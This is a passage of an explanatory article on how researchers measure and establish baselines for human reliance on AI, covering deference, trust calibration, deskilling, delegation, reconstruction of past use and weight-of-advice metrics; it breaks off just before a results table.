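# Baseline measurements of human reliance on AI

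## What reliance on AI means and what a baseline records

Reliance on AI means letting an AI system's output shape what one believes, produces or decides. A student who reads a chatbot's summary instead of the chapter is relying on AI, and so is a doctor who changes a diagnosis because AI software flagged something. A baseline is a dated measurement that researchers can repeat later to see what has changed. A baseline for reliance on AI records how far people shift their answers toward an AI's, whether their trust in the AI matches its accuracy, what they can do without it, and which tasks they hand over to it.

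*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a mammogram study from Craiova, Romania, contains several of these. Ten radiology residents read 112 breast examinations. For each breast, they chose a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and rated their confidence. Four weeks later they reread the same images, this time seeing their first answers and the output of a commercial AI system. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7%. When the software had found nothing, 67 changes went down the scale and 12 went up. When it reported high suspicion, 63 went up and 3 went down.

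The residents' changes look like deference, which means moving one's own answer toward the AI's after seeing its advice. But some residents may have raised the category just because they looked again at a breast with a real abnormality, and nobody reread the images without AI as a check. A count of changed answers can also miss part of the AI's influence. The residents' confidence changed about twice as often as their categories did, and mostly upward.

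Deference is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so a person can defer to an AI without trusting it much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The Craiova residents had to give a reason for every category they changed. For 70 of the 216 changes they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment", for 79 they answered that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for the other 67 they had different or unclear reasons. A resident who changes a category after looking where the software points and seeing a mass has deferred without needing much trust.

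Trust calibration is how closely a person's expectation of an AI system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. If a resident expects the software to be right on 95 scans in 100 and it is right on 80, the resident overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The confidence ratings from Craiova don't show how accurate the residents expected the software to be, because they concern the residents' own readings.

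Even a perfectly calibrated resident would not know which 20 scans the software had got wrong, so a further concept is needed. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. In Craiova, 131 of the changed categories moved closer to the joint judgement of two expert radiologists and 80 moved away from it. The study used that judgement, not biopsy, as its standard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which reliance was much less appropriate. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, and made some of them wrong on purpose. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

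Unaided skill is what a person can do when AI is unavailable. In the first session in Craiova, which measured this skill, the residents matched the experts' exact category in 46.6% of readings. Detecting deskilling, the loss of an unaided skill that a person once had, also requires a later test without AI. These residents had 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, so if they scored poorly in 2030, only the earlier score could help show whether they had lost the skill or never acquired it.

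In all of this the resident still reads the scan. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself or giving it to another person. In some breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which Dembrower and colleagues replaced the second radiologist with AI. No human forms an opinion at that step, so there is no deference to measure. Some work did return to humans, since arbitration between disagreeing readers rose by 38%. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, for any case in which a person adopts the AI's answer or lets it stand. That definition is convenient in an experiment, but it groups a doctor who dropped her own diagnosis with one who never made any, and a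 baseline should count them separately.

### The person alone, the AI alone, and the two together

Suppose a hospital reports that its doctors, working with an AI system, read 85 of 100 scans correctly. Here are four invented hospitals where that is true.

| Hospital | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 85 | Doctors copy the AI |
| B | 85 | 70 | 85 | Doctors ignore the AI |
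| C | 75 | 75 | 85 | Each catches some of the other's errors |
| D | 80 | 95 | 85 | Doctors reject much correct advice |

An administrator who sees only the figure of 85 cannot tell these hospitals apart. Hospital D would get better results if the AI read alone, and hospital B gains nothing from the AI it pays for.

The double-reading study shows how a joint score can mislead. Final accuracy was 80.8% when AI made the first reading and a radiologist the second, against 85.0% when a human made the first reading. The score was lower because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set, not because the radiologists relied on it too heavily. The radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes; when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made it.

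Studies often lack one of the three performances. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compares an AI system for prostate biopsies with the unaided consensus of 11 pathologists, but no pathologist in the study worked with the system. As the paper acknowledges, the results therefore cannot show how pathologists would use, accept or reject the system's output.

A baseline needs at least three totals, but even these leave out a good deal. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed 500 brain MRI cases with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. They were right both times in 362 cases and wrong both times in 10. With the model's help, they corrected 104 diagnoses and changed 24 from right to wrong. They were therefore right in 386 cases without the model and 466 with it, a gain of 80, but those totals don't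 show the 24 new errors.

Researchers try to record the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer for every case, because agreement is hard to interpret without the first answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments asked for the person's own answer first. If a doctor and an AI would independently have agreed on 80 scans out of 100, and the doctor's final answers match the AI's on 90, the 90% agreement overstates the doctor's reliance. The doctor held out in half of the 20 disputed cases, and whether that was wise depends on who was right in each.

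### Measuring the same people or new ones

Scores like these become outdated quickly, and Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. Studying this requires repeated rounds of data collection, called waves. The two basic designs are the panel, which measures the same people in every wave, and the repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same questions each time.

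If 400 of 1,000 adults surveyed accept a wrong answer from a chatbot in 2027, and 400 of 1,000 do so in 2029, a repeated cross-section would show that the overall level held steady. A panel might show that 150 of the original 400 had become more careful while 150 other people had started accepting wrong answers. A panel can also show whether the people whose AI use increased were the ones whose unaided skill dropped. This makes it the natural design for studying deskilling, though it does not prove that AI was the cause.

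Panel members drop out, get used to the tests, and age together. A panel of adults recruited in 2027 will never include anyone who was a child that year unless researchers add new members. A repeated cross-section does include those people. It could show that 20-year-olds in 2035 write worse without AI than 20-year-olds did in 2027, even if none of them ever lost a skill.

A survey of panel members can still report the kind of result a repeated cross-section gives. All 5,119 respondents in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) belong to a standing pool called the American Trends Panel, but the headline trend compares shares of the population. It reports that 33% of US adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49% did in February 2026. These shares don't show how many of the 2024 users had since stopped. Some of the 16-point difference may also come from a change in the question. In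 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard of chatbots.

### Which baseline is still possible

By early 2026, AI had reached most American adults in some form. Pew Research Center found that 24% used chatbots daily and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, with another 10% unsure whether they did. Worldwide, OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December, up from more than 900 million in February.

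A baseline from before chatbots can come only from old records, such as exam results, earlier surveys and archived work. The 51% of US adults who don't use chatbots are a poor substitute. They are probably older than the users, since 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT and only 28% of those aged 50 and over do. Some of them also get AI-written answers, because if 60% of adults read AI summaries and 49% use chatbots, at least 11% must read the summaries without using a chatbot.

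Delegation is different because agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, are only beginning to reach ordinary users. Meta launched its agent Muse in August 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. They required a $100-a-month plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises uses such as looking out for apartments, rearranging volunteers' shifts and, once the user approves, requesting a refund on a television that has since become cheaper.

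Having an account does not mean that a person delegates decisions to AI, and these figures do not show how often users keep that approval step. More detailed counts of use would not solve this problem. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, gives the example of two people who each call on AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a core argument. Ru also distinguishes performing a step from directing it. A person can leave most of the work to AI while still setting the goal and judging the result, or can do the work by hand within a framing that the AI supplied. A baseline of delegation would need to record both who performs each step and who directs it. Researchers who start now would be describing people who already use AI for answers. Many of these people have not yet let it act for them, though that may soon change.

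### The calculator objection

One objection to tracking reliance on AI is that an increase may be reasonable. People stopped doing long division by hand once calculators were cheap, and hardly anyone thinks they should have resisted. If AI reads mammograms better than a resident does, the resident should defer to it more, and a measured rise in deference would reflect good judgment.

Much of this is right. At the invented hospital D, more deference would mean more scans read correctly. Ru, discussing research on shifting mental work to outside tools, finds that the evidence does not justify equating all such shifts with general cognitive decline, although repeatedly handing an activity to AI may keep people from acquiring or maintaining that skill. The comparison with calculators is weaker on accuracy. A working calculator gives the right answer to practically every sum entered correctly,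 so following it every time is appropriate reliance. AI systems make mistakes, on some tasks far more than on others, and their accuracy changes from one version to the next.

A baseline lets researchers measure how reliance changes without assuming the change is good or bad, and people who hold the calculator view need it as much as anyone. Suppose that people who at first disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 40% of the time in 2027 and 70% of the time in 2032. The calculator view looks sound if the AI was right in 60% of those disputes in 2027 and 95% in 2032. But if it was right in 60% of them in both years, people had become more willing to defer to a system that was no more likely to be right.

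## Why past reliance is hard to reconstruct

That comparison between 2027 and 2032 works only if somebody in 2027 recorded how often people switched to the AI's answer and how often the AI was right. Without those records, a researcher in 2032 could ask people what they remember, look for other old records, or try to get hold of the AI system that people used in 2027. This occasionally works. More than fifteen years after Facebook reached students, three economists estimated its effect on the students' mental health using a survey designed for other purposes. But most of what a baseline of reliance contains is harder to recover.

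### Remembering how much one used a tool

The cheapest way to reconstruct past reliance is to ask people. Researchers have long done this for phone and social media use, and they can now check the answers against software logs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons between reported and logged use, most of them about phones, with a combined sample of about 52,000. The correlation was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the reports rise exactly in line with the logs. Squaring the correlation shows that logged use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in reported use.

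Averaging self-reports across a group usually doesn't remove the error. Of the 49 average self-reports that Parry and colleagues could check, only 3 fell within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Because the errors vary in size and direction, a later researcher also can't correct them by dividing by a fixed number. The pooled estimate was an overstatement of 21%, but the uncertainty around it ran from a 6% understatement to a 54% overstatement.

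People find it hard to count things they do often and in the middle of other things, and much AI use is like that. Someone may ask a chatbot a dozen small questions in a working day and read several AI summaries they didn't ask for. Pew found that some people aren't sure whether they read such summaries.

Simple questions about AI use can get accurate answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised study, permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points according to activity in the ChatGPT accounts provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports. But the students only had to say whether they had used AI, not how much. They were less accurate about what they had used it for. In their reports, 17% said they had drafted text with AI and 14% said they had edited with it, but the logs showed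 that both were more common.

Embarrassment may explain some of that gap. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a US liberal arts college, found that 25.2% of students reported using AI to write essays, but warned that students may under-report uses they consider improper. The overall pattern of answers resembled usage logs from ChatGPT and Claude, so embarrassment probably didn't distort all the answers. But if writing essays with AI becomes respectable, more students will admit to it, and later surveys will show a rise even if actual use hasn't changed.

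The errors matter most when they lean in one direction. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans to rank the ways they used chatbots for personal questions. The participants then ran their chat histories through a tool that used an AI model to sort each message into one of eight roles, or none. In four of the roles, the user wants the AI to say what to think or do ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?"), while in the other four the user wants help working it out, such as a list of options.

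Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. When a "tell me" role was among a participant's three most common uses, the participant had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for "help me" roles. Participants may have interpreted the categories differently from how the model applied them, although 51 accepted its analysis as accurate after seeing it. If their errors are typical, surveys that ask people to recall their use will underestimate past reliance, because people overlook the uses in which they hand over the most judgement.

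Even a person who remembers the work may forget which part of it the AI did. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and helped with half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and said where the idea and the wording had come from. The estimated chances of naming the idea's source correctly were:

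| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Person | 38% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, so a score of 38% means that people who had written up an AI's idea in their own words mostly took the idea for their own. They also overestimated their accuracy on ideas by 12 percentage points. These errors arose within a week, and a researcher in 2032 would be asking people to recall five years.

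### Judging what the tool did

Even people who remember exactly when they used AI might be wrong about how much it helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The programmers had worked on the software projects for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

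Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken 119 minutes and believed they had taken 80.

These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. That difference is hard to notice because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

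The developers also reported the times themselves, but they did so task by task, and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the uncertainty range around the 19% slowdown extended almost to zero. METR considers the misjudgement the more robust result, since even a slowdown near zero is far from the 20% speedup that the developers believed in. The size of the slowdown is also specific to early 2025. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up such work, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that METR's follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers. But without the trial, a historian who interviewed these 16 people would have recorded that AI made them a fifth faster.

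People make a similar mistake about very small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,691 participants, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy". In one, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them, with or without a chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved by AI |
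|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People knew roughly how long the tasks would take them without AI. They expected AI to cut that time by more than half, but it made hardly any difference. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, partly because typing or pasting in the question took so long.

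Participants also used AI more than people expected to. Those who had a chatbot available used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group who only read the tasks chose AI for 33%. The second group said how they would prefer to do each task, so the gap may partly reflect convenience. Someone might prefer to do a sum in their head but still use the chatbot when it is just below the answer box.

Experience did not correct the mistake. In the third experiment, some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do two alone. When both groups could then choose, those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone was faster, but the people who had just used AI were less inclined to agree that it was.

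Yu and colleagues mostly compared one group's predictions with another group's results, so they did not test memory. There is some reason to think that people's recollections would be no more accurate than their predictions. The developers in METR's trial had used the tools for many hours by the time they looked back, but their estimate had moved only from 24% to 20%, so they seem to have remembered what they had expected.

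A person's account can also be accurate and still leave out what happened to others. *Vibe Coding* cites a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work. It compares the survey with telemetry (automatic records of that work) from the company Faros AI. The telemetry showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing proposed code changes. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers. The individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. A developer who remembers finishing more code in those months may be right but not know how long colleagues spent checking it.

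### When the standard moves

Ratings that people gave at the time don't depend on memory, but they can still be hard to compare because people's standards can change. Suppose that Ana, who writes reports for a living, rates her ability to write without AI at 8 out of 10 in 2027 and 5 out of 10 in 2030. In both years she also writes a report without AI, and an editor who doesn't know which is which gives each one 70 out of 100. Her writing has not changed. In 2027 she is comparing herself with colleagues who write their own first drafts. By 2030 she has read hundreds of polished AI drafts, and her idea of a 10 has risen.

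Psychologists call this response shift, a change in the standard people use to rate themselves. It can also hide a real loss of skill. Ana's colleague Ben gives himself a 7 in both years, while the editor's marks for his unaided reports fall from 70 to 55. His rating stays the same because he compares himself with the people around him, who have got worse at the same rate. A researcher who had only the self-ratings would conclude that Ana had lost skill and Ben had not, when the reverse is true.

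One remedy for response shift is to ask Ana, in 2030, to rate her 2027 writing again by her current standard. If she gives it a 5, the apparent drop disappears. But she has to remember how well she wrote three years earlier, and the ratings were supposed to replace that memory. Her answer may also be influenced by what she has since come to believe about AI and writing. The editor's marks are much better evidence, but nobody can collect them later unless Ana kept a report that she certainly wrote alone.

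The same difficulty can affect questions about reliance itself. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants to compare their AI use with their ideal amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. If only 10 of 52 similar people say in 2030 that they use AI more than they would like, they may have cut down, or they may use it twice as much and no longer mind. Usage records could distinguish between these explanations, but the answers alone could not.

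### Records that nobody kept

AI chats leave more of a record than most human advice does. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study requested their data from ChatGPT or Claude and supplied 140,834 messages, dating back to December 2022. The researchers could use these to measure a trend that nobody had planned to study. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's message asked the AI what to think or do rose by about 40% a year. Such messages stayed a roughly constant share of everything people sent.

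This is a success for reconstruction. A model sorted 140,000 messages into nine categories, which few research teams could have done by hand. On a test sample, its choices matched those of two human experts 72% and 74% of the time, which is respectable with that many options. Better AI makes reconstruction easier, and future models may recover more from old conversations than anyone can now.

Researchers can reconstruct past reliance only if the conversations still exist. In one study, 932 people started the survey, 139 met the criteria, which included regular personal use and more than 50 past conversations, and 52 completed the study. It did not include people who had tried a chatbot and given up, and anyone who had deleted old chats could not supply them. To protect privacy, the researchers received only labels, dates and totals, not the conversation text. That was sensible, but it means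 that someone who prefers different categories in 2032 cannot sort the same messages again.

Public collections have other gaps. WildChat, which Cheng and colleagues also used, contains millions of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It over-represents heavy users and has no demographic data, so researchers can't use it to tell whether younger people relied on AI more than older people. AI companies hold far more data, including users' feedback on Claude's answers, but outsiders can study only what the companies release.

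Even a complete chat history would lack much of the information needed for a baseline. It reliably contains the AI's advice, but often omits the person's answer before the advice and their final one. Someone who asks whether to accept a job offer may not mention which way they were leaning, and rarely comes back to report what they did. The history can therefore show that people asked the AI for decisions more often, but usually not whether they followed them.

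Unaided skill leaves even less evidence, because there is no record of what people could do without AI unless they took a test without it. Old work is a poor substitute, since an essay from 2027 might have been written by the student, a chatbot or both. Zindulka and colleagues could distinguish participants' work from the chatbot's because their software controlled when participants could use the chatbot and logged what they did. Ordinary word processors keep no such record, and the same paper cites research in which people did little better than chance at recognising AI-written text.

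### AI systems that no longer run

If an AI system is no longer available and its accuracy was never measured, records of what people expected from it can't show whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Suppose a 2027 survey shows that people expected a certain chatbot to answer 80% of medical questions correctly. By 2032 the company has withdrawn the chatbot, and nobody had tested it on such questions. A researcher tests its successor instead, finds that it gets 95% right, and concludes that people in 2027 underestimated the AI by 15 percentage points. But if the old chatbot was right only 65% of the time, they overestimated it by 15 points.

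Stored answers help with part of this. If a hospital kept 1,000 of the old chatbot's replies, doctors could still grade them and learn how accurate it was on the questions people asked, as they worded them. But the doctors could not give it a new test or see whether it would have changed an answer when someone objected. They would need a working copy of the model for that, and few researchers will have one unless somebody archived it.

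Reconstructing past reliance also requires knowing which model people used and how it was set up. Zindulka and colleagues recorded that their chatbot ran on the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini, along with the standing instruction they gave it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues recorded how much reasoning they allowed each of three models. A person who remembers using "ChatGPT" in spring 2025 can't supply such details. Once a model is no longer available, repeating an old experiment with a newer one answers a different question. Rerunning METR's trial with today's tools would show whether those tools speed developers up, but not how Claude 3.7 Sonnet affected developers' speed in 2025.

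### How the Facebook study succeeded

One successful reconstruction used Facebook's early spread. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from one US college to another before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 consecutive waves of the National College Health Assessment, a large survey of students' health.

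Braghieri and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Facebook reached college A in autumn 2004 and college B a year later. Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, the share of students reporting depression rises from 20% to 24% at A and from 22% to 23% at B. Students at B did not yet have Facebook, so their 1-point rise estimates what would have happened at A without it. The other 3 points of A's rise are the estimated effect of Facebook. The colleges can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey wave, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison does not require that assumption.

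"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The paper notes that this estimate covers only college students, relies on their own reports of their health, and doesn't capture the effects of features Facebook added later.

None of the failures described above stopped this study. Students had answered the health questions at the time, so nobody had to remember 2005 in 2022. They only had to report how they felt, not judge how Facebook had affected them. Their standards for describing their own health may have shifted over the years, but a shift that affected all colleges alike would cancel out in the comparison. The economists also did not need a working copy of the 2005 website, because they were studying what happened after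 it arrived, not how it had responded to a particular user.

All of this depended on two lucky facts. Facebook had reached different colleges at different times, with students adopting it quickly, and someone had been asking students the same kinds of health questions throughout. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) similarly used differences in when television was introduced to show that it had significantly reduced turnout in American elections. This was possible decades later because governments had counted the votes and kept the records.

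ChatGPT became available to the public in much of the world at once, so there was no similar group that got it later to serve as a comparison. OpenAI's Dots did reach some people earlier than others, but the early group had chosen to pay for a more expensive plan. They were probably keener on AI than people who waited for the cheaper plan, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the agents with existing differences between the people.

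The best opportunities to reconstruct past reliance are probably in institutions. Hospitals buy mammogram software at different times, the contracts are dated, and screening programmes record how many cancers they find, so a later researcher might well be able to estimate how the software affected detection. But the detection rate measures the radiologist and AI together. It wouldn't show how often radiologists deferred to bad advice or how well they could still read a scan alone. Those would need separate records. Similarly, the Facebook study estimates what happened when a college got Facebook, but it can't show how much any one student used it or why.

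### Measuring before the change arrives

The alternative is to take measurements before a technology arrives. In 1973, a Canadian town that researchers nicknamed Notel was about to receive television. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth and colleagues took measurements there just before broadcasting began and again afterwards, as McMillen recounts in *The Town Without Television*, a comic about the research. *The impact of television* (Williams, 1986) collects the results from Notel and two other communities.

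The Notel researchers could choose what to measure, but Braghieri and colleagues were limited to what a health survey had asked. If the survey had left out depression, they could not have gone back to add it. The Facebook study is stronger in other respects. With one town, it is hard to separate the effect of television from anything else that happened there in the same years. The other two communities help somewhat, but not as much as hundreds of colleges do.

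It is late to look for a community in a rich country that chatbots have not reached. Researchers who want to study AI agents can still find many people who have never used one, and can choose their measures now. The table shows what they could recover in 2032 if nobody took measurements for this purpose.

| Evidence | Could a researcher recover it in 2032? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When an institution introduced an AI tool | Recoverable | Contracts and announcements carry dates |
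| Exam results, votes and health survey answers | Recoverable | Institutions collect and keep them for other purposes |
| The effect of AI on one of those outcomes | Partly recoverable | It requires similar places that got the AI at different times |
| How often people used AI, and for what | Partly recoverable | Chat histories survive for some users, but memory is unreliable |
| How accurate an old AI system was | Partly recoverable | Experts can mark saved answers, but can't ask a withdrawn system anything new |
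| How people's own view of their skill changed | Partly recoverable | Old ratings survive, but people's standards may have moved |
| Who thought of an idea in a text written with AI | Mostly lost | Writers often take the AI's ideas for their own, and few programs log the source |
| What a person would have answered before seeing the AI's advice | Lost | People seldom write it down |
| How accurate people expected the AI to be | Lost | Unless someone asked at the time, later experience colours the memory |
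| How long a task would have taken without AI | Lost | The person did it only once, and guesses poorly |
| What a person could do without AI | Lost | Nobody can give a test in the past, and old work may contain AI's help |

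## Deference to AI advice

Experiments on deference record a person's answer before they see the AI's advice, because it can't be recovered later. Most use the judge-advisor system, a procedure that psychologists developed for studying advice between people. The judge, who makes the decision, answers a question alone, sees the answer of a human or machine advisor, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this procedure because a wrong final answer alone doesn't show whether the AI misled the person.

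### How far people move toward the advice

When answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a human wrote 40% of a news article and AI wrote the rest. The advisor says 60%, and the person settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, because the person moved three quarters of the way to the advisor's estimate. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it.

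The formula fails when the advice equals the first answer, because it divides by zero. Such advice may still have an effect, for instance by making the person more confident. The formula can also give extreme scores when the advice is close to the first answer. If the first answer is 40, the advice 42 and the final answer 45, the score is 2.5. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. Researchers often drop such cases or cut the scores off at 0 and 1. A baseline has to state which was done, because a later team that chose differently could find a change where none had occurred.

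A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, therefore added a two-stage model of whether people took the advice at all and, if they did, how far they moved toward it. Their participants were students who did the task in the example above in a laboratory. When the advice was further from their first answer, students were more likely to take it, but those who did moved a smaller part of the way, so a single average would combine two opposite effects.

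### Following right and wrong advice

Many decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, have no intermediate answer. For these, researchers can count how often people's final answers match the AI's when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The table gives invented results for Maria, who answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Maria's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | Maria ends with the AI's answer |
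|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Maria's final answer matches the AI's advice on 71 of the 80 questions where the advice is correct (89%) and on 16 of the 20 where it is wrong (80%). But on 60 of the 100 questions, she had given the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such questions because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

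Their two measures use only the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. For Maria, it is 21 out of 30, or 70%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps the right answer when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. For Maria, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for both.

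Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance (how often people switch to the AI's advice when it is right and they were wrong) and relative self-reliance (how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI is wrong), because a change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The size of both differences was uncertain, with ranges from about 1% or less to 25% or more. People who saw examples seem to have been more willing to accept advice in general, whether it was right or wrong.

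A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people are able to tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The results showed no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

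### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Maria gets 75 answers right. If she had copied the AI every time, she would have got 80, although her relative self-reliance would have been zero. So the paired measures describe how she uses advice, but not how much her mistakes lower her score or how she could do better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both questions. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compares the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

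Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones, so the doctor is right on the other 35 blurred scans. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on every sharp scan and the doctor on every blurred one, getting 45 + 35 = 80 right.

The doctor doesn't notice this pattern and follows the AI on 30 scans of each kind. She gets 29 of the sharp scans right and 23 of the blurred ones, 52 in all. Her reliance level is 60%, against an ideal of 50%, so by this definition she relies on the AI too much. If she had followed the AI on the best 60 scans to follow it on, she would have got 76 right, compared with 80 at the ideal level. She therefore loses 4 correct answers by following the AI too often (the reliance loss) and 24 by following it on the wrong scans (the discrimination loss).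 Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining human and AI could add to the better of the two alone. Always following the AI would give 60 correct answers, so the divisor is 80 − 60 = 20, and the losses become 0.2 and 1.2.

Guo and colleagues distinguish between how often people follow AI advice and whether they follow it on the right questions. They applied this distinction to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

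The ideal score can only be estimated. If every case is different, estimating it from the experiment's own results comes close to assuming that the ideal decision-maker knows the answers, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. The method also needs many cases, so it suits a large baseline study better than a short survey.

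### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Both kinds of loss should shrink if people learn which advisers to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each discussion, they answered the question again.

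In the first four discussions, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

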